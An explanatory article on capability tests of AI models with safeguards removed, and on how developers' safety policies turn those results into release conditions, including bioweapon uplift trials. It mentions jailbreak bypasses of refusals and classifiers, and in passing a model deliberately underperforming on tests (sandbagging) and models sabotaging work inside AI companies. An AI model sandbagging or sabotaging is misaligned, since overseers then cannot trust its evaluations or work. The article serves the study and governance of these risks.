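# Capability tests on AI models without safeguards, and the decision to release

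## What a test without safeguards measures

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone do severe harm. Most of these tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, attacks on computer systems, or a model's ability to carry out AI research on its own. They are usually called capability evaluations, and they measure what a model is able to do, whether or not it would normally refuse. Government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and nonprofit groups also run capability evaluations.

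The public version of a model is often poorly suited to capability tests because its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around it. Testers therefore often use a safeguards-off version, which has some or all of these protections removed. Developers publish at least some of the results in a system card, a report released with the model that covers its tests, safeguards and risks. How to respond to a worrying result is less settled. Someone still has to decide who may use the model and on what conditions, and a score alone does not determine the answer.

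### Refusals, classifiers and monitoring

Safeguards are measures against misuse. Developers use several in layers, and the innermost is built into the model itself. A model that has only learned from a vast body of text has broad abilities but doesn't reliably decline any requests, so developers give it refusal training. They train it to imitate examples of refused requests, and they reward the answers preferred by human raters or by a second AI model working from written principles. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, describes a weakness of this training, which is that current methods "modify surface-level behaviors without altering underlying model capabilities". A few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo the training.

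Classifiers are programs outside the model that check the request, the answer or the model's internal activity, and block what looks dangerous. Some are language models prompted with a yes-or-no question about the text, and others are smaller programs that take little compute. A stricter setting on any classifier stops more attacks but also blocks more vaccine research and defensive security work. A patient user can also split a dangerous task into pieces that each look harmless, or spread the pieces over several accounts.

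Monitoring is partly meant to catch that user. Developers keep logs, look for patterns across conversations, pass flagged cases to human reviewers and cut off offenders. Before any of this, the developer may ask for proof of identity, and may give verified customers wider permissions than anonymous ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post on the company's preparations for releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, describes the same layering of trained refusals, then classifiers, then detection after the fact. A trick that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block is called a bypass, or jailbreak.

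### What "without safeguards" can mean

Because safeguards come in layers, testers can remove one layer and leave the rest. The term "a model without safeguards" is used for three quite different things.

One kind of model without safeguards is the helpful-only model, which its developer has trained to comply with requests, including harmful ones. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers may have to make such a model specially. They often train for usefulness and refusal at the same time, so there is no earlier version that is useful but hasn't been trained to refuse. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers made one from gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model of August 2025, whose parameters (the numbers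 it learned in training) anyone can download, run and alter. The researchers ran an extra round of training that rewarded compliance with unsafe prompts. Refusals of such prompts fell to nearly 0%, while the model's results on a standard set of hard science questions stayed about the same. The science results matter because a low score on later tests would have meant very little if the extra training had damaged the model.

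Some tests "without safeguards" use a finished model with only its outer classifiers switched off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two configurations of a single model, released in June 2026 with the same parameters. Fable 5, which is for the general public, has additional classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 has the relevant classifiers removed and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic describes its tests of Mythos 5 as "without safeguards", but the model has still been through the training that shapes Claude's behaviour, and the company used a separate helpful-only version for some other tests in the same document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published a month later, uses "helpful-only" for a version with no safeguards at all. Anyone comparing scores across such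 documents has to check which safeguards each tested version lacked.

The same pair of models shows how much a classifier can distort a capability score. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity task, the system sends the request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5's results on cyber tests are therefore close to those of Opus 4.8. They fairly represent what the public would get, but don't measure what the underlying model can do.

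In the last version, testers go beyond removing safeguards and train the model to be better at the dangerous task itself. Wallace and colleagues did this to gpt-oss and called it malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an adversary with real expertise and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and trained it on specialist datasets, including laboratory procedures in which another model had planted errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking puzzles. Testing such a version measures what someone could train the model to do, which may be much more than it can do when released. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) justifies the exercise on the ground that malicious parties could modify a downloadable model in the same way.

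All three kinds of test depend on elicitation, which means testers' efforts to bring out a model's full ability through good prompts, tools such as a browser or a terminal, repeated attempts, and sometimes extra training. In their safety policies, developers commonly promise tests that do not underestimate the model, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. This promise is hard to keep because a low score may reflect poor elicitation rather than a weak model.

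### Why testers remove them

A refusal hides a model's ability but doesn't remove it. Someone could find a way to bypass the refusal, or an outsider or employee could steal the parameters and run the model without classifiers. Someone could also retrain the model if its parameters are public or if the developer sells a service that lets customers adapt it to their own data. Bowen and colleagues list all of these as reasons to measure the worst case before release.

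A low score can come from inability, refusal, or deliberate underperformance (sandbagging), and the score alone does not show which. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends that developers keep low-refusal models for testing, because ordinary safety training hides abilities that even poorly resourced attackers could currently reach through jailbreaks or basic retraining. These hidden abilities would matter less to the release decision if bypasses became hard to find and the model's parameters were secure.

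A company that builds a helpful-only model, one without safeguards, purely for testing takes on a new risk, because the model is an attractive target for theft. Bowen and colleagues think strict security and restricted access can manage this risk, which seems right for a well-defended laboratory but less obvious for a small one.

### One question, asked two hundred times

An invented example shows how the scores differ. An examiner writes one question about a laboratory procedure for growing a virus. The cells keep dying halfway through, and the model has to name the mistake. She puts the question to the model a hundred times, each in a fresh conversation, with every safeguard on. Then she puts it to a helpful-only version of the same model another hundred times, with the classifiers off. For comparison, she also tests a much weaker model that never refuses.

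| | Refused or blocked | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, safeguards on | 93 | 2 | 5 |
| Strong model, safeguards off | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Weak model, no safeguards | 0 | 95 | 5 |

The strong model scores 5% with safeguards on and 80% with them off. The 5% is a reasonable estimate of what an ordinary user gets by typing in the question as it stands. It doesn't measure the model's ability, because the weak model also scores 5% and its theft would be far less worrying. It also doesn't measure how well the safeguards hold, since the examiner didn't try to get around them. If a user finds a rewording that gets through half the time without changing the quality of the answers, the score rises to 40%. Even without rewording, a user who asks twenty times has about a 64% chance of at least one right answer, if the tries are independent and nobody closes the account. Whether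 somebody closes it depends on monitoring, which the test doesn't measure.

The 80% is an estimate of the model's ability on this question with this much elicitation. Better prompts or tools might raise it. It doesn't show that a person with the answer could grow the virus, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. To measure how much a model helps people, researchers run an uplift trial, which compares people who do a task with the model and people who do it without. The 80% also doesn't show whether a textbook would have worked just as well, or how many people could get access to the version without safeguards. More generally, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to make results informative outside the setting of the test.

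Real results can be as lopsided as the invented ones. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused. After malicious fine-tuning, it passed the baseline set by human experts. Wallace and colleagues attributed the improvement partly to the end of the refusals and partly to added skill, so the whole increase should not be read as ability the model already had. Removing safeguards does not always reveal a dangerous model. On tests of finding errors in laboratory procedures, where the released model had seldom refused, the retrained version still fell short of the experts.

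### What a decision on release needs

Deciding whether to release a model requires knowing what it can do without safeguards, how strong its safeguards are, and who will have access to it. Capability evaluations measure only the first of these.

A different kind of test, the safeguards evaluation, measures how hard it is to get harmful help from a model with its safeguards on. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out how a developer should run one. The developer should state what the safeguards must prevent and against which attackers, list the safeguards it will use, and gather evidence, preferably with outsiders trying to bypass them. It should then plan regular retests, because new bypasses keep appearing, and decide whether all this is enough. OpenAI reports a result of this kind for Astra, which refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cyber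 jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure measures resistance to one set of attacks, not how well Astra can hack. The capability results that OpenAI charts in the same post come from a configuration with wider cyber permissions than the default one.

Bowen and colleagues measured both ability and compliance with dangerous requests in models from 2024. They had no helpful-only versions, so they estimated ability with multiple-choice chemistry questions too bland to set off refusals. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75%. The researchers then turned the questions into openly dangerous requests. o1 complied with 10% to 15% of them and GPT-4o with 50%. The percentages are rough because there were only 39 such requests, but the gap is wide, and capability scores alone would not have shown it. Both kinds of test give only a lower bound on the danger,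 because testers may miss an ability or a way to bypass the safeguards.

The meaning of the other two numbers depends on who has access to the model. A general release opens it to any paying or registered user. Under trusted access, only vetted users get a version with fewer safeguards. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer control who uses the model or which safeguards remain. Users' abilities also matter. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno argues that the same model can pose very different levels of risk when used by a novice, a trained expert or a state programme, because each starts with different skills and materials.

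Developers connect test results to decisions through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which a policy requires some response. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, for example, covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached this threshold, though it admits that it is difficult to be fully confident. It responds with real-time classifiers, controls on who may be exempt from them, rewards for people who report bypasses, and security against theft of the model's parameters.

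Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards and access limits are taken into account. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what other models and tools already make possible. A very capable model can pose little residual risk if its safeguards hold, and little marginal risk if an equally capable model is already free to download.

There are three views on how far a test without safeguards should decide who gets the model. The first is that the result should decide release, so a model that proves too dangerous with its safeguards off stays out of general use. The second is that the result should decide which safeguards the developer must have in place before releasing the model. The third is that only residual or marginal risk should count, and the test is one input to estimating it.

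## How developers' own policies turn test results into release conditions

Large AI developers have included versions of all three views in their written safety policies. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its later comparison lists twelve companies that had published such a policy. Under a typical policy, a model that reaches a capability threshold needs stronger safeguards, and a named executive or committee decides whether those safeguards are good enough. The companies write these policies themselves and can rewrite them, although lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre for AI governance.

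### The first proposals

In May 2023, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues at several companies and universities proposed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers test both what a model can do and whether it tends to do harm, and use the results in decisions about training, release and security. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that the model itself pursued harmful ends. Under this rule, a developer could still release a model that showed such abilities in tests without safeguards, but would need unusually strong evidence that release was safe.

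Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy that September. It paired levels of ability with sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels or ASLs. According to GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, covered risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards, in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the model's ability to act on its own. For the rating before safeguards, testers were to look for the worst case, including by training versions of the model for the particular misuse with no safeguards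 in place.

The second score decided release. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or below. This rule could block a release, but the result depended on the safeguards as much as on the model. OpenAI could release a model that scored critical at hacking with its safeguards off, provided it scored medium with them on. A mistake in testing the safeguards would therefore have mattered as much as one in testing the model.

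OpenAI also required dependable evidence that a model that scored critical before safeguards would not begin tasks at that level of danger without explicit instructions. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the next version, describes this as the old framework's only sentence on misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions.

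### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* replaced the earlier scores with two levels, High and Critical, which both describe what a model can do without safeguards. OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, defines High as an ability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as one that could open unprecedented new routes.

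The framework defines these levels more specifically for each area of risk. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable software flaws. OpenAI describes a Critical model as one that, given suitable tools and access, can discover new flaws in many strongly defended systems and build working attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. In AI self-improvement, the third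 area, a model is High if its effect is roughly equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

To find out whether a model has reached a capability level, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best tools available. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report and the evidence on safeguards in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from across the company, reviews both reports, judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

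Under OpenAI's framework, if a model reaches High capability, the company must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before release. If a model reaches Critical capability, the company must also do so during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Restrictions on customers have no effect on a model that employees already use inside the company or that a thief copies before launch. At Critical, OpenAI must also halt development until it has specified safeguards that would reduce the risks sufficiently.

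OpenAI had to apply the Critical rules in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical as one reason for tightening controls throughout training. The company kept work on Astra paused until staff could move it to more secure systems. Its new monitoring was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI later released Astra as a Critical model, so a Critical rating did not permanently block release in practice.

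Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, no capability result rules out release outright. A model rated High can go on general release if OpenAI's leadership accepts that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. AI Lab Watch objects that this standard is so vague that it "sounds necessary and sufficient for any dangerous capability level". The objection is fair, because outsiders can dispute the findings OpenAI publishes with each major release but have no fixed standard to judge them against. Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, regrets the loss of the low and medium levels because they gave outsiders a scale for comparing models well short of the danger point.

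The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. This introduces a test of marginal risk into a policy otherwise based on residual risk.

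In May 2026 OpenAI added a *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal obligations, but said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The Financial Times reported, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ*, 2026), that the company disbanded its Preparedness team in late July and divided the work among other teams. In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It still used the Critical threshold from 2025 when it classified Astra on 1 September.

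### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic's system cards call them CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers help with known kinds of weapon for people with basic technical training. CB-2 covers new weapons that could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as COVID-19.

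A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to making such weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model would let this team take a new agent from design to use without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, as it would otherwise have to. Anthropic revised this definition in May 2026, shortly before having to judge Mythos 5 against it.

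The baseline for CB-2 is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so a model can cross the threshold even if a rival already sells one that is just as capable. OpenAI's High level for biology similarly uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. A fixed baseline stops the threshold from rising each time a competitor releases something dangerous. It also means that crossing the threshold doesn't show how much risk a new release adds.

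For CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the kind of safeguards it applies to Opus 5, which it calls ASL-3 protections. For CB-2, it promises protections at least as strong across a wider range of uses. It recommends considerably more for the whole industry, including security at roughly level four on the research organisation RAND's five-level scale, but does not commit to meeting that recommendation unilaterally.

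The other two thresholds have less to do with public users. One concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage important work, most likely inside AI companies. The other concerns automated research, especially research on AI itself. Although this is Anthropic's best-known safety policy, it has no threshold that a dangerous result on a hacking test would cross. Anthropic covers cyberattacks in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to meet a California law and which sorts models into tiers of cyber ability.

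Anthropic has also become less specific about how it will test. Its first policy set numbers, such as using 1% of a model's training compute for elicitation and leaving a sixfold safety margin before the next level. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. The second version, published that month, replaced the numbers with a general duty to match the effort of likely attackers. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 still told testers to assume that bypasses and theft were possible, and therefore to test models without safety training that might hide their abilities. Version 3.4 contains no such instruction, and Anthropic says in it that it cannot give highly specific detail in advance about which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's 2026 system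 cards show that it still tests models without safeguards, but it could stop without breaking the policy.

Anthropic now compiles a Risk Report every three to six months, covering test results, safeguards, the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify it. If the company launches a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of its risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. If the case for proceeding relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

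### The pledge to pause

Under the simpler release rule in the May 2025 policy, Anthropic could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold. It could deploy a model that had crossed the threshold once the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a further test had confirmed that the model needed nothing stronger. These conditions already varied with the user. For general access, safeguards had to withstand intensive attempts to break them, while for sufficiently trusted users Anthropic could rely on access controls and monitoring. The same capability result could therefore lead to trusted access for one version of a model and general release for another.

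Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, mainly because of competition. It argued that if one careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development, and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also found fixed lists of future safeguards too rigid.

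The tests had also become harder to interpret. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. A pledge to stop at a certain level is harder to apply when it is unclear whether a model has reached it.

Anthropic's new policy still promises to delay development and release in two cases. The first is when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good safeguards,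 in which case it will delay until its own are at least as good. In April, after questions from readers, Anthropic clarified that it is also free to pause in other circumstances.

The first promise applies when waiting would harm Anthropic least. A commitment to stop is most valuable when a rival is close behind and the temptation to continue is greatest, but Anthropic now promises nothing in that case. Both promises also depend on what competitors are doing, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies. The competition argument has some force, since a pause by one company would not make a rival's model any safer, but it supports a collective rule better than it supports leaving each company to decide. Anthropic seems to agree on this point. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive calls for legislation on testing, auditing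 and the speed of AI development (Amodei, 2026).

The February rewrite also left the standard for safeguards open to dispute. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their systems are safe, and acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as one. Its goals for improving safeguards are easier to check. One was to build an internal method that would match everyone in its public reward programme combined at finding ways around its chemical and biological classifiers. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reported reaching this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with reward programmes run between April and September. Outsiders learn more about the safeguards from this result than from a capability score, although Anthropic judged the result itself.

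### Google DeepMind and Amazon

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (third version, September 2025) uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. The company runs early-warning tests, giving the model tools and other aids that bring out more of its ability, and sets an alert level that the model is meant to reach before the threshold. If a model reaches a threshold related to misuse, developers prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The company releases the model generally only after an internal governance body accepts the safety case.

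Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) separates "maximal capability evaluations", which look for the upper limit of what a model can do, from safeguards evaluations, which check whether the protections are adequate. A model reaches the threshold for biological and similar weapons if it could provide expert-level instruction that would enable a non-expert to produce and use one reliably. The help must go materially beyond what other publicly available research and tools provide, so the threshold depends on marginal risk. If strong open-weight models spread, a new Amazon model could fall below the threshold without being any less capable. Senior leaders review the safeguards and make the final decision on release.

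| Policy | Capability test | Response to a dangerous result | Who decides | Does any result forbid release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Without safeguards, then with them | Lower the score to medium | Company leadership | Yes: high or critical after safeguards |
| OpenAI, 2025 | With almost no refusals | High: safeguards before release. Critical: also during development | Company leadership, advised by Safety Advisory Group | No, if leadership accepts the safeguards |
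| Anthropic, May 2025 | Without safety training | ASL-3 safeguards and a further test | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No, but release waits for safeguards |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Method left open | Planned safeguards and a risk assessment | The same two; board and trust also approve if marginal risk is central | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | With tools and other aids | Safety case | Internal governance body | No, but release waits for approval |
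| Amazon, 2025 | Upper limit of ability | Safeguards that pass a separate evaluation | Senior leadership | No, but release waits for safeguards |

### Who judges that a model has crossed a threshold

Under all these policies, the company decides whether its own model has reached a threshold, which can involve a lot of judgment. For example, Anthropic has a threshold for automated AI research. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one, so if computing power and better methods normally make training nine times more effective in a year, the doubled rate would be 9 × 9, or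 81 times.

No single test can measure the risk from automated R&D. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

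Five days later, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold for doubled progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation in the filing that it based this on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

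The policy does not automatically ban release, even for a model that has crossed this threshold. Anthropic must have an outsider review any Risk Report that covers such a model if the public version leaves out important information. Whether Anthropic must also delay the model depends on what it knows about its competitors.

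## Biological weapons tests that did not settle whether a threshold was crossed

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called the ASL-3 safeguards, than it had used for any earlier model, although it had not established that the model needed them. Its policy required these safeguards for any model that crossed the forerunner of today's CB-1 threshold, which concerns help for people with basic technical training. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the policy also required them for any model not yet shown to be sufficiently far below that threshold, so an unclear test result was enough to require them. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

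### Opus 4 and the space between two marks

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 divides its tests into two kinds. A rule-out test checks for abilities that a dangerous model would need, so a model that fails it is probably below the threshold. A rule-in test has to show that a model is above the threshold, which is a higher bar. It usually requires a trial with human participants, so it is slower and more expensive. Most of the tests on Opus 4 were rule-out tests. Passing one removes a reason to think a model is safe but doesn't prove that it is dangerous.

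Opus 4's results pointed in different directions:

| Test | Marks set in advance | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with human participants | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control group's score; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

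In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, the consulting firm, graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the Claude Opus 4 group averaged 63%, and the group using Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, averaged 42%. Every participant made critical errors.

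Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was within the range Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company considered it too close to the limit to rule the threshold out. The margins of error support this caution, because the trial was too small to distinguish an acceptable result from an alarming one. Anthropic gave each of the two averages behind the ratio a margin of 13 percentage points. Opus 4 multiplied the control group's average by more than five if that group's true average was 12%, but by less than 1.7 if it was 38%.

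The scores were also hard to interpret. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that five times the control group's 25% would be 125%, and that Anthropic didn't say whether scores could exceed 100%. Still, in July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic.

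Anthropic called the protections provisional and said it might relax them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It aimed them at bypasses that would let someone extract long chains of weapons-related help, rather than at single facts anyone can look up. To make the model's parameters harder to steal, it also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them. However, the biological classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026, eleven months after Anthropic introduced them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

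### What Mythos 5 could do

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it was already treating its strongest models as past the lower threshold, CB-1, by default. It was harder to determine whether Mythos 5 had reached CB-2, which concerns new weapons and the replacement of scarce specialists.

The automated tests for CB-1 no longer gave much evidence of whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology tasks, against a mark of 0.80. On a set of virology questions that include images, it scored 0.56, while human experts averaged 0.221. Even Claude Sonnet 3.7, which came before Opus 4, had beaten the experts on this set, so another pass added little evidence. A third test involved the checks that gene-synthesis companies run on their orders. Mythos 5 produced workable designs that got past at least one check for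 two of ten pathogens, while the lower of Anthropic's two alarm levels required all ten.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for CB-2 using unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, so that the model could not have memorised the answers. In one test, the model received measurements for some unfamiliar RNA sequences, predicted the values for others, and designed new sequences meant to score highly. Dyno had given the same challenge to 57 people since 2018, many of them among the strongest candidates in the American job market for this work. The model's average score was higher than those of three-quarters of these people on design and nine-tenths on prediction. In another test, it predicted whether altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. It did better than a specialised protein model and, unlike earlier Claude models, did not get worse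 when Anthropic supplied training data that could mislead it. Anthropic says both skills are necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological agents.

Two trials with people tested the threat more directly. In the first, five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models, developed catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. In the second, on chemistry, seven researchers with PhDs worked with the model and three with the internet alone. Those with the model received significantly more help, and Anthropic rated the overall uplift as moderate. Specialists who tested the model separately rated it higher in chemistry than in biology, and put its chemistry at or near a specialist's level.

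The result that most worried Anthropic came from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Six biologists with PhDs, three specialists in the relevant field and three generalists, were each paired with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Outside graders estimated that the work would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI. Anthropic concluded that access to the model may have cancelled out the specialists' advantage, which is relevant to CB-2 because that threshold concerns whether a model can replace specialists.

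Six teams are too few to show with any confidence that specialist knowledge had stopped mattering. If all six were equally good, generalists would still take the top two places by luck one time in five. The specialists could also have had a modest advantage but been unlucky over the two days. All six teams had the model, so the exercise cannot show how far apart the two groups would have been without it. Graders estimated the time saved rather than measuring it.

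### Why Anthropic judged CB-2 not crossed

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, mainly because of two weaknesses, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". First, the model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and when it did, people needed their own expertise to tell the promising ones from speculation. Second, its strategic judgment was poor. It often identified a flaw in a plan but continued with it, and it repeatedly gave optimistic estimates that it withdrew under pressure from reviewers.

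Anthropic gave broader reasons for caution about the high scores. In its experience, AI systems do less well in real work than on neatly specified tests, and users still need both scientific expertise and skill with language models to get the best science out of a model. The company also had no laboratory evidence on whether the model's biological designs would work. Such evidence could have changed the judgment in either direction.

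The threshold covers only models that can replace rare specialists, and this wording mattered as much as any of the above. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-funded expert team developing a new biological weapon and materially improve its chances of success. A model that helps people who are already experts can therefore add considerably to the danger without crossing the threshold. Anthropic also thought Mythos 5 might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

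Anthropic added safeguards anyway. Fable 5's extra classifiers send advanced biology questions to an older model, and vetted researchers can apply for access to what the classifiers block. These measures are close to what Anthropic promises in its July policy for a model that does cross CB-2, so the verdict on the threshold made little practical difference to public access.

The classifiers do not prevent theft of the model's parameters, and Anthropic kept its existing security against that threat. It admitted that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining the model's biological abilities without safeguards, though it did not believe such states were prioritizing this. It rated the catastrophic risk from new weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model. Anthropic kept that rating, with "substantial uncertainty", in its next company-wide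 assessment, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the assessment.

Later decisions have relied on this one. In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, so it gave Opus 5 the same protections as Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, again "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards on its public version.

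### Why a low score settles so little

A model may fail a task because of a bad prompt, a broken tool or too little time, so a failed test gives only a lower bound on its ability. A test meant to rule out a capability is useful only when testers have good reason to think they have brought out nearly everything the model can do.

Anthropic's results show how easily a test score can understate a model's ability. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on the first virology task, below the 0.81 of its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic traced the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps the marking scheme gave credit for, and did not believe the model had become less capable. While preparing these tests, it discovered that faulty tool calls had slightly lowered the published scores of Opus 4.8. On the RNA challenge, Mythos 5 improved on most measures when it had more time and could read graded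 reports of earlier attempts. Better prompting and software would probably reduce some of the weaknesses reviewers found, such as invented citations and losing track of constraints in long sessions.

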